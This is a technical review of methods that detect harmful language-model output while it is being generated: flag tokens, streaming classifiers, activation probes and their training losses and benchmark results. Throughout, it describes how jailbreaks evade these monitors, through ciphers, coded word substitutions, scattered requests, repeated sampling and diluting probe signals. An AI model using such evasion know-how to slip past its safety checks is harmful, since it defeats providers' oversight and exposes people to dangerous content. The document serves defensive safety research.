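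A model can instead be trained to flag a response only after finishing it. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Wang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Self-Guard* (2024) by training a model in two stages to end each response with a tag that marks it as harmful or harmless. Like other checks on a finished response, the tag comes too late to stop a streamed response from reaching the user. A response cut off at its length limit also has no tag, unless the provider makes the model add one. Wang and colleagues tested the method only against fixed jailbreak prompts, not attacks that adapted to the defence.

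| Method | Position of the verdict | Text available to the model | Can it separate two draws from one prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | First token | Prompt | No |
| Red flag token | Any token | Prompt and response so far | Yes, once they differ |
| End-of-response tag | Last token | Prompt and complete response | Yes, after the response ends |

### From flagging to self-correction

In the original method, the provider's software decides how to respond to a flag. In October 2025, the researchers revised the method so that the flag instead prompts the model to reflect on its response and correct it. The flag can do this because it is an ordinary part of the model's vocabulary, so once generated, it becomes input for every later token and can change what the model writes next. The original training suppressed this effect through the second loss term, which taught the model to continue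 as if the flag were not there.

Reflection has an advantage over automatic stopping when the flag is wrong. If a novelist's harmless scene is flagged, software that stops every flagged response would cut it off, while a model that pauses to reconsider might conclude that the scene is fine and finish it. With reflection, a lower flagging threshold would therefore disrupt honest users less.

But letting the model reflect after a flag also makes the verdict depend on chance again, because the reflection is sampled text. Suppose the flag misses 2% of harmful responses, and the model wrongly continues after 5% of correct flags. The combined miss rate is 2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%, or 6.9%. An attacker would need about 14 times as many attempts as with no check, compared with 50 times if every flag stopped the response. A provider could use both approaches, letting the model reflect after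 a moderate score and stopping the response after a high one.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues used an earlier, less flexible method. They trained a model to write a reset token when its response turned harmful and then to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that this form of training, which rewards preferred responses over rejected ones, might accidentally make the model more likely to write the harmful text before the reset.

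Some later methods use the model's judgement without training it to produce a new token. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues use the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. When a prompt is harmful, models often show a strong internal signal to refuse at this marker, and inserting the marker mid-response brings the signal back. A provider can therefore insert it at intervals and stop the response if the model would now refuse. This suggests that safety-trained models already recognise much of their own harmful output, and that a red flag token works partly by giving them a way to report it.

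*Think Twice, Generate Once* also needs no additional training of the main model, which pauses at intervals to assess its partial response. This reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 5.9%. Each round of reflection takes extra computation, so a small predictor estimates from the prompt how many rounds are needed. An attacker who makes a harmful request look simple and harmless may therefore get fewer rounds, so the protection again depends partly on a judgement of the prompt.

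By 2026, researchers had also trained reasoning models to produce a reflection token during generation and then recover from harmful output. *TRACE* (Garg and Yu, 2026) tracks the risk of harm during generation without using a reflection token. When risk appears, it alters the model's internal activations to steer the rest of the response towards harmless content. It also records each change, which a provider could use to review why a particular response was steered.

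## How does a separate classifier judge a response while it is being written?

A provider can train a second, usually smaller model to score the main model's responses as they are written, which leaves the main model unchanged. The main difficulty is the training labels, because most datasets label whole responses as harmful or harmless. A streaming classifier has to score a prefix, the part written so far, and the same prefix could often begin either kind of response.

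Suppose a response is an ordinary crime story for 119 tokens and becomes a usable fraud script at token 120. The dataset labels the whole response harmful, but the developer must decide what score the classifier should give at token 50. The score could be low because the text so far is harmless, or fairly high, as a forecast, if stories that open this way often turn into fraud scripts.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators often disagree about which tokens are harmful, so the Qwen team asked them to mark the first harmful sentence instead. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) tried to label tokens automatically. One method marked a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave it very different probabilities. Another asked an AI model to delete words until the response became harmless, then marked the deleted words. The researchers found these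 labels unreliable and settled on a rule based on parts of speech.

### Predicting the final label

Anthropic's first streaming classifiers predicted, as a response was being written, whether the finished response would be harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the training data from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests that covered the rules, then wrote harmful and harmless responses to each request. Other steps removed accidental refusals and added variety through translation, rewording and known jailbreak techniques. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

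The classifier is a language model with an extra layer that produces a score sₜ between 0 and 1 at each token t. If y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the training loss is

L = λ × L(next token) + ∑ₜ [−y log sₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − sₜ)]

The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting. The second term compares the score at every prefix with the label of the complete response, so the target in the fraud example is 1 at both token 50 and token 150.

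Copying a response's final label back to its earlier tokens trains the classifier to estimate the chance that the response will be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks neutral openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful response. That is true of a single response, but training averages over many. If 5 of 100 training responses with the same opening are harmful, the average loss for a score of s at that point is −0.05 log s − 0.95 log(1 − s), which is lowest when s = 0.05. The more serious problem is that the estimate depends on the mix of training data. If 80 of the 100 responses were harmful, the classifier would learn a score of 0.8 for that opening, even if the deployed model produced a harmful response only once in a hundred draws.

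A single score above the threshold stops the response, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the classifier partly on its cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. Suppose a harmless response of 400 tokens has scores near zero except for a jump to 0.9 at token 40. The jump adds 2.3 to the loss above. With the cumulative maximum, the 0.9 counts at all 361 positions from token 40 onwards and adds about 830 in total, so training penalises isolated spikes in harmless responses much more heavily. In a harmful response, scores can fall after one high score without adding to the loss.

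The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore introduced the maximum gradually:

prediction at t = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁ … sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. If the first two scores are 0.3 and 0.1, the second prediction is 0.1 at the start, 0.2 when ω is 0.5 and 0.3 at the end. The researchers found that using the maximum improved performance, as did larger classifiers and more training data.

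### Finding where the harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from October 2025, instead estimates whether the text is already harmful. Training it requires a label for every token, which the Qwen team generated in two steps. In the first step, several language models continue the response from each prefix, and a classifier for complete responses judges each result. This step flags a prefix if at least 85% of its continuations are judged unsafe or "controversial", a category for content on which policies differ. The team chose 85% because the resulting labels agreed well with human labels.

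This test alone would overestimate the risk, because models sometimes continue harmfully from a harmless prefix. In the second step, a much larger Qwen model therefore judges only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The first token that both tests flag marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier ones are labelled safe.

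To test the timing, the team used 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence. However, *Predict, Don't React* points out that the marked sentence came first in the response in 91% of cases. A check that flagged the first sentence of every response would therefore score 91%, and because the test includes no harmless responses, its false alarms would not be counted. The result gives little evidence about whether the classifier detects harm that begins later.

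StreamGuard, the classifier described in *Predict, Don't React*, is trained to forecast how harmful the continuations of a prefix are likely to be. Four models each write four continuations of the prefix, an automatic judge scores all 16, and the average score becomes the training target. If 4 of the 16 are clearly harmful and the rest clearly harmless, the target is 0.25. Because the target reflects what models tend to write after that prefix, the forecast depends less on the mix of the dataset. On the same 813 responses, the largest StreamGuard model missed 4.9%, and the Qwen classifier of the same size missed 7.9%. On a separate set of harmless but alarming-looking responses, their false alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6%.

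Independent tests of Qwen3Guard-Stream show that judging text without knowing what follows can lead to frequent errors. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used its smallest version to screen GPT-4o's responses to harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The system wrongly refused 28.4% of these requests on average. One typical error was stopping at the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. The classifier also missed 17.2% of jailbreak attempts that hid their purpose in innocent-looking text.

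Their remedy is a second check that runs when the classifier flags a token. The same classifier, with a trained add-on, writes a summary of what will probably come next, reasons about the whole and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are unsafe. Together with further training of the classifier, this cut wrongful refusals to 7.2% and successful attacks to 12.5%. Nearly all of the fall in wrongful refusals came from the second check, and the fall in successful attacks came from the extra training. However, the system samples the second verdict at a temperature of 1, so it can change from one attempt to the next, as SAGE's can.

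### Harmless first, harmful later

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid token labels in *Kelp* by making an assumption about how harmful responses develop. Kelp takes the main model's internal activations as its input, so it isn't a fully separate classifier. It combines these activations with a small memory that it updates at every token, so that evidence of harm can build up over the response.

If developers train such a classifier only on its score at the last token, it may perform well at the end but fluctuate before then. Any high score along the way would stop the response. Kelp's training loss discourages this in three ways:

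- The first ten tokens of every response have a harmless label, and the last ten have the label of the whole response.
- A second term adds up all the changes in score from one token to the next, which favours long stretches with a steady score.
- A third term penalises any fall in the score, because a response that has already turned harmful should not count as safe again.

Suppose a harmful response has four scores. If they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, the absolute changes total 0.8 and the score never falls. If they are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, the absolute changes total 2.4, including a fall of 0.8. The loss is therefore lower for the first sequence, even though both start and end at the same values.

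Li and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful responses that the check flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On one test set, a version with the memory but without the special loss had an F1 of 84.3 out of 100 when only its final score counted, but 50.9 during streaming, when any high score along the way counted as a flag. A classifier can therefore judge complete responses well but still do poorly during streaming. Adding the special loss raised the two figures to 84.6 and 83.3. But the loss needed the memory to work. On the same test set, adding it to a simpler classifier without memory lowered streaming F1 from 49.8 to 41.2.

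Labelling the first ten tokens harmless is wrong for responses that are harmful from the first word, so it may delay some flags slightly. It also discourages the classifier from flagging a response based on the prompt before the model has written anything. But Kelp could still learn to wait ten tokens and then judge the prompt. Li and colleagues' benchmark can't easily show whether this happens, because it contains only one response from each model to each prompt, generated without random sampling.

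Token-level labels may not be necessary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) works without them by tracking safety signals already present inside a trained model. Its F1 averaged 84.3 on three sets of responses, 7.3 points above the best streaming classifier in its comparison.

### The prompt shortcut

HaloGuard 2.0, from November 2026, labels each token according to whether the harm has begun. For most of the data, an AI judge located the starting point by quoting the first harmful passage. For a later set, a model wrote the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the developers knew exactly where the harm began. In responses that turn harmful partway through, tokens within 16 positions of the change count three to five times as much in the loss.

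These labels weren't enough to teach the classifier at what point in a response to flag harm. Only 3,122 of the 144,721 harmful responses in the first training set (2.2%) had any harmless text before the harm. The classifier could therefore get most labels right by judging the prompt, which *HaloGuard 2.0* calls a shortcut.

To test the classifier, the developers built 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt and two responses. One response turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. Because the prompt was the same, the classifier could use only the responses to tell them apart. The table shows how the classifier did after its first round of training, and what would probably happen if someone sampled many similar responses to the same prompt.

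| Responses flagged | Share of pairs | Likely result of repeated draws |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% | Harmful draws are stopped and harmless ones continue |
| Both | 45.8% | All draws are stopped |
| Neither | 40.4% | All draws continue |
| Only the harmless one | 0% | Harmless draws are stopped and harmful ones continue |

For 86% of the prompts, the classifier gave both responses the same verdict, as a prompt check would, so checking the response lost its main advantage.

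The timing of the flags also suggests that the classifier relied on the prompt. In the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. An intermediate version of the model raised 37% of its false alarms on ordinary benchmarks within the first three tokens. After one token, this version gave an average score of 0.59 to the harmless responses it eventually flagged and 0.24 to those it did not flag.

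*HaloGuard 2.0* also argues that a classifier that used the response would sometimes have flagged only the harmless response in a pair. This argument is weaker, because the classifier separated 46 pairs, all correctly, and it could not have separated any by using only the prompt. It therefore made some use of the response, though far too little.

### Corrective training

If every training prompt that mentions malware is harmful, a classifier may learn to flag the word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers' earlier prompt classifier, therefore paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject. For HaloGuard 2.0, the developers also paired harmful responses with harmless ones on the same subject.

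About half of the 106,043 newly created responses were harmful. Each harmless response was paired with a harmful one that answered the same prompt with similar wording and length, so a classifier that relied only on the prompt would misclassify one response in every pair. About half of the harmful responses began with harmless text, such as an overview, a warning or a refusal.

Two failed attempts show why the pairs had to be built carefully. In one, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the classifier began to treat whole subjects as safe. In the other, different models wrote the harmless and harmful twins. The classifier then got 88% of the matched pairs right, up from 13.9%, but its F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers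 suspect that it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style, and they later used the same model to write both twins.

In the final stage of training, the developers trained a copy of the first classifier on the new pairs, then averaged its weights with those of the original. The averaged classifier scored an F1 of 83.6 on the six benchmarks, up from 72.8. The miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5% and the false alarm rate from 23.0% to 14.3%. The largest gains came on two benchmarks made up mostly of harmless responses to alarming prompts, as one would expect if the classifier now relied less on the prompt.

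Some of the improvement may, however, come from tailoring the classifier to these six benchmarks. The developers based the new training examples partly on the first classifier's mistakes on them. They removed copies and near-copies of the test items, but the classifier still trained on the kinds of example it was later tested on. They also used the benchmarks to choose its thresholds. F1 was still 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from the training examples.

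*HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair score for the released classifier, so it is unclear how much of the shortcut remains. Results from an earlier round suggest that averaging brought some of it back. The copy trained on the new pairs caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through a response and had a benchmark F1 of 76.3. After averaging, the catch rate fell to 47.6%, while F1 rose to 81.0. A provider concerned about repeated sampling might therefore prefer the unaveraged copy, despite its lower F1.

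### Evidence from other work

Other research has found similar patterns in training data. StreamGuard's developers report that all the harmful responses in their four training datasets came from harmful prompts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a related shortcut in the training data of several classifiers that judge complete responses. Developers often use safety-trained models to write the harmless responses and models without safety training to write the harmful ones. In two of the datasets, responses to harmful prompts that contained refusal phrases were almost always labelled harmless. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a response with a refusal phrase as harmless, even when harmful content follows the phrase. An earlier version of HaloGuard also had this weakness.

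These findings are better evidence for the proposed cause of the prompt shortcut than for how many other classifiers have it. Running matched pairs through Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and Kelp would test more directly whether they have it too.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much information a classifier loses by ignoring the response. The researchers collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven.

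The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether each exchange was harmful. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of examples that are harmful. The best classifier scored 0.885 when given both the prompt and the response, while classifiers given only the prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.51. Classifiers trained on complete responses reached 85–95% of their full performance after about a third of the response.

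This is encouraging for per-token checks because it suggests that much of the evidence appears early enough to act on. It also suggests that whether a classifier takes the shortcut depends on its training data. When most responses to malicious prompts are safe, a classifier can't do well by judging the prompt alone, so training rewards it for using the response. However, the comparison is mainly between different models' responses to the same prompt. Several responses sampled from one model may be harder to tell apart, since they are likely to be more alike.

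### Reading the response together with the prompt

A classifier that never sees the prompt can't use it as a shortcut. Sharma and colleagues built a streaming classifier like this in 2025, with a separate classifier for prompts. But a response can look harmless without the prompt that explains it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, or to answer in metaphors. The response might then appear to be about cooking to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

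In the older system, the prompt classifier was supposed to block attempts to set up such a code. Part of the protection therefore depended on checking the prompt, which an attacker can keep varying. Attackers also scattered the pieces of a request through a longer, harmless-looking text. These prompts were hard to recognise until the model began to put the pieces together in its response.

Disguises like these usually make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A disguised answer that gets past the classifier may therefore be wrong or incomplete, which lowers the attacker's chance of getting useful help from each draw. But the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

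In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the response with the prompt as context. It can recognise a substituted word because it sees the prompt's definition, and it can detect a scattered request once the model starts to reassemble it. It cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, but human testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query.

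A classifier that also sees the prompt can again rely on it as a shortcut. For their exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues used their existing prompt classifier, which already worked well on prompts and responses together, without training it specially for the task. It may therefore rely heavily on the prompt, though their tests with human attackers don't measure this. That would matter most for ambiguous prompts, where most sampled responses are harmless.

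The provider could run the exchange classifier alongside one that receives only the response. The response-only classifier can't use the prompt as a shortcut, and the exchange classifier can interpret coded answers, so they should make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination as a possible extra layer of defence but tested the simpler design.

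## Can the model's internal activations do the checking?

A separate classifier has to interpret a response that the main model has already processed. To choose each token, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold the information the model uses to predict what comes next, including what the text is about. A provider can therefore train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations instead of the text. Google has added probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

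A model may represent harm in its own output even while it complies, because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. A model writing the fourth step of a fraud needs some representation of the first three steps and their purpose. Safety training adds refusal as a further behaviour, and a jailbreak only has to suppress that. *HARC* (2026) describes harmfulness and refusal as directions, which are patterns of activation that strengthen as a concept becomes more present. In some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two directions were clearly different, so an attack could in principle weaken one and leave the other intact.

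*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety-related activations can persist when a jailbreak succeeds. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on the first few tokens of a response detected harm using a different part of the activations than the one that controls refusal. Both results fit Kwon's finding that a simple classifier still recognised harmful requests from the activations after the model had begun to answer them.

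A probe can only detect what the model can interpret. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on text in five simple ciphers. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. When Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode the ciphers, the AUROC was about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing. After they fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, the same probe's AUROC reached up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. Probes may therefore help with coded answers that a text classifier can't interpret.

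### Evidence from disclaimers

Models that have just written something harmful sometimes add a warning that it is illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, used this habit to test whether a model recognises harm while it is still writing. At selected steps, their software takes a copy of the response so far, adds "Note that this is", and measures how strongly the model expects the words "illegal and unethical" to follow. If those words consist of n tokens d₁ to dₙ, the score is

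L = −(1/n) × ∑ᵢ log P(dᵢ | prompt, response so far, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

A low score means the model expects the disclaimer. The researchers stopped a response if its score fell below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. In one response about identity theft, the score was 4.37 after a general introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful details, and rose to 5.29 after closing remarks about prevention, so a check only at the end would have let the response through.

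The timing of the checks mattered a great deal on Qwen2.5-7B. Under one automated attack, 26.7% of its responses were safe with no defence and 28.8% with a single check at the end. Checking a random 5% of the decoding steps raised the figure to 93.1%, and checking 20% raised it to 96.0%. On Mistral-7B, 86.9% of responses were safe with just a single check at the end.

For their main tests, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to sharpen the score. The copy did the checking, and the original model wrote the responses. Across seven attacks, the share of safe responses rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. The original models also did well as checkers. On three of the attacks, the share of safe responses was 90.3% with the original Qwen as the checker and 93.1% with the fine-tuned copy. For Mistral, the figures were 87.4% and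 97.8%. This is good evidence that the models could recognise much of their own harmful output before fine-tuning.

However, the score measures the probability of particular words, so it is only indirect evidence about the activations. The score also depends heavily on the wording. Under one attack, it averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", so some of the signal may come from how common each phrase is. The method also worked less well on some other models. Even with training, only 75% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 61% from GLM-4-9B were safe under an attack that hides and then reassembles the request.

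Checking random steps also gives a persistent attacker some extra chances, because the software checks a new random selection of steps each time the attacker samples a response. If a response contains only ten harmful tokens and the software checks 20% of steps, it has an 11% chance of checking none of the ten.

### The linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues use the activations directly. Their probe joins the activations from every layer at token t into one long list, ψₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

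zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

P(harmful | tokens up to t) = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Training learns only the weights W and the constant b. The raw score zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and σ converts it into a probability. A logit of −4 gives a probability of 1.8%, 0 gives 50% and 4 gives 98.2%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, W has about 188,000 weights, so the probe adds almost no computation.

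A single token can produce a misleadingly high logit. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 around it have −4, the average is −3.25, a probability of under 4%. Without averaging, that token would score almost 100%. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best.

In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average:

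eₜ = γ × zₜ + (1 − γ) × eₜ₋₁

Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average responds. The software then stores only one number for each response, instead of the last 16 that the window requires. However, the average lags briefly behind changes in the logits. If γ is 0.1 and the logits jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average takes seven tokens to rise above 0. The researchers didn't try the moving average in training because the window was easy to implement and worked well.

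### Learning from one label per exchange

The probe's training data has only one label for each exchange between a user and the model, as did the data for Anthropic's first streaming classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with two responses, A and B, that share a harmless opening. A then turns harmful and is labelled 1, while B stays harmless and is labelled 0. With ordinary cross-entropy, training on A pushes the score during the shared opening towards 1 and training on B pushes it towards 0, so the probe would learn to give a harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

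Their solution is to give more weight to the tokens that the probe itself scores as harmful:

L = ∑ₜ wₜ × [−y log σ(z̄ₜ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z̄ₜ))]

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / ∑ₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 or 0. The sums start at the 16th token, when the first full window is available. The constant τ controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A very small τ would put nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one would weight every token equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

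Suppose each of A's 100 opening tokens has an averaged logit of −4, and each of the 20 harmful tokens that follow has an averaged logit of 4. These are the scores a provider would want. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the 100 opening tokens count as serious errors, and the average loss is 3.35. With the weighting, the opening has only 0.2% of the weight, and the loss falls to about 0.02. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

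False alarms in B still produce a large loss. If 119 of B's 120 averaged logits are −4 and one is 4, the 4 gets 96% of the weight and the loss is about 3.9. With equal weights, the loss would be only 0.05. Weighting tokens by confidence in either direction would not work, because it would again penalise the probe for confidently scoring A's opening as harmless.

### Tests on red-team exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the threshold used, the probe flagged 0.1% of the ordinary chats in WildChat.

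The attack success rate was highest with neither the averaging nor the weighted loss, lower with one of them, and lowest with both. The weighted loss did better than the cumulative maximum that Sharma and colleagues used for their classifiers. With activations from all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

The researchers compared the probe with two fine-tuned classifiers that score the text. The probe did better than the classifier built on a small internal model and almost as well as the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which matters because scientists are most likely to trigger such a check by accident.

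The 1.4% may also be too low. The researchers graded each complete response for harm but counted the attack as stopped if the check flagged any token, even one near the end. The set of exchanges was also fixed, so nobody had tried to find responses that this probe would miss.

### Combining a probe with a classifier

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best results, with a much lower attack success rate than either check alone. Combining the two text classifiers needed more computation but brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test exchanges themselves, which may have made all the pairs look slightly better than they are. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

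To see why the probe helped so much, the researchers measured the rank correlation between the checks' scores, which is 1 if two checks rank the exchanges in the same order of suspicion and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs.

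This matters against repeated sampling because a second check that is less similar to the first should catch more of the responses the first one misses. But the correlation covers all the exchanges, including many easy ones, while a persistent attacker ends up with the rare responses that both checks score low. The two checks could agree more often on those responses than they do overall.

Averaging also works differently from letting either check block a response. Suppose the blocking threshold is 0 and the classifier's logit is 3. If the probe's logit is −1, the average is 1 and the response is blocked. If the probe's logit is −5, the average is −1 and the response continues, even though the classifier alone would have blocked it. In Anthropic's production version, the classifier runs only when the probe's score passes an initial threshold, so a response that scores below it continues without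 being checked by the classifier.

### Keywords and longer memory

Because the weighted loss concentrates on the highest scores, a probe can learn to react to a few technical terms that biologists and chemists use all the time. He and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious passage is not enough to trigger it. For harmless exchanges, they also added a penalty when the scores varied widely between windows.

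At a false alarm rate of 1%, this detected about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. Those probes already had an AUROC of up to 0.974, so a high AUROC can still leave much room for improvement at a low false alarm rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful cases at the same false alarm rate. The improved probe still did worse on long, harmless conversations full of specialist vocabulary.

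A linear probe with a moving average also quickly loses information from earlier tokens. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that updates a small memory at every token, much as Kelp does. They trained it on activations from Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The data was long records of AI agents at work, divided into passages that each cover one request, action or explanation. An AI judge labelled more than a million of these passages, which gave the probe far more information about where harm begins than a single label per exchange would.

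The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that judged the text of each passage. Both used thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on this kind of data and Kimi K3 was not. On isolated requests about hacking, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe at low false alarm rates.

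Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out on Beam without the probe. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell by a factor of about 15, from 8.27% to 0.56%. For an attacker who can keep trying, the more important figure is the number of harmful behaviours with at least one unflagged success, which fell only by a factor of about 5, from 77 to 16 out of 88.

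Most of the flags also came before the model began its answer. Those flags were based on the request or the model's reasoning, so the replay gives less evidence about how well the probe distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. In the main test, too, the probe detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful assistance.

### Methods that need little or no training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, follow the path of the activations during a response without training a classifier. They first collect activations from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, which form two clouds of points. At each token, they measure how far the model's current activations are from the centre of each cloud, taking the cloud's spread into account, and compute

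risk = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the harmful centre

The risk rises as the activations leave the harmless region and approach the harmful one. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations usually lay between the two regions, and they moved towards the harmful one as the model wrote its response. On average, Vicuna-7B entered the danger zone almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens.

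TrajGuard averages the risk over a window of eight tokens and eight layers, then smooths it with a moving average. If the smoothed risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the response and asks the model itself to judge the text so far. If the model judges the text unsafe, TrajGuard ends the response. Otherwise, it resets the risk score and lets the response continue.

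Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks' average success rate fell from 52–75%, depending on the model, to 2–10%, an average defence rate of 95%. Cipher attacks still succeeded 10–19% of the time. Replacing the judge with a classifier trained on such attacks cut this to 4–10%, so the original judge had caused some of the misses.

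TrajGuard still needs the judge. Without it, TrajGuard wrongly flagged 18.4% more harmless prompts than the undefended model refused, compared with 1.0% more with it. The activation check is therefore sensitive to harmful content but raises too many false alarms to be used alone. As with OpenAI's two-step check for GPT-6 Astra, a harmful response gets through if either step misses it.

*NExT-Guard* uses the activations of an existing safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, instead of those of the model that writes the response. It passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts. To find those related to harm, the method takes each feature's highest activation in every labelled example and computes

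s = (mean on harmful examples − mean on harmless examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature with means of 3.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0 has an s of 1.0. Doubling both standard deviations would reduce s to 0.5, so features that respond more consistently score higher. NExT-Guard keeps about 32 features with the highest values of s. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its s, adds up the results, and stops the response if the total passes a threshold.

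The researchers also marked the first harmful token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard's first flags tended to fall close to these tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and another streaming classifier often stopped responses earlier. This suggests that NExT-Guard relies less than the other two on the prompt or on isolated keywords.

NExT-Guard's lead in accuracy is less convincing. Most of its 7.3-point advantage over the best streaming classifier comes from one of the three sets of responses, where it had an F1 of 88.8 against 63.7. It was 3.4 points behind on one of the other sets and 0.2 points ahead on the other. The labelled examples came from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If they included the dataset with the large gap, NExT-Guard may have benefited from having examples labelled by the same rules as the test responses.

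### Attackers who adapt to the probe

Most of these tests used attacks developed without the probe in place. The table shows what each method needs and whether the attackers could react to it.

| Method | Labelled data | Could attackers react to the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | About 1,000 examples, or none for the untrained version | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One label per exchange | Not in the probe's own tests, but yes for the complete production system |
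| He and colleagues | One label per exchange | No |
| Alfano and colleagues | More than a million passages | No, the attacks were replayed |
| TrajGuard | 18,000 instructions | No |
| *NExT-Guard* | One label per example | No, standard test sets only |

He and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a probe could try to dilute or smooth out the signals it depends on. Liu and colleagues leave open whether TrajGuard would withstand an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. Customers of a hosted service can't see the activations, which makes such attacks harder.

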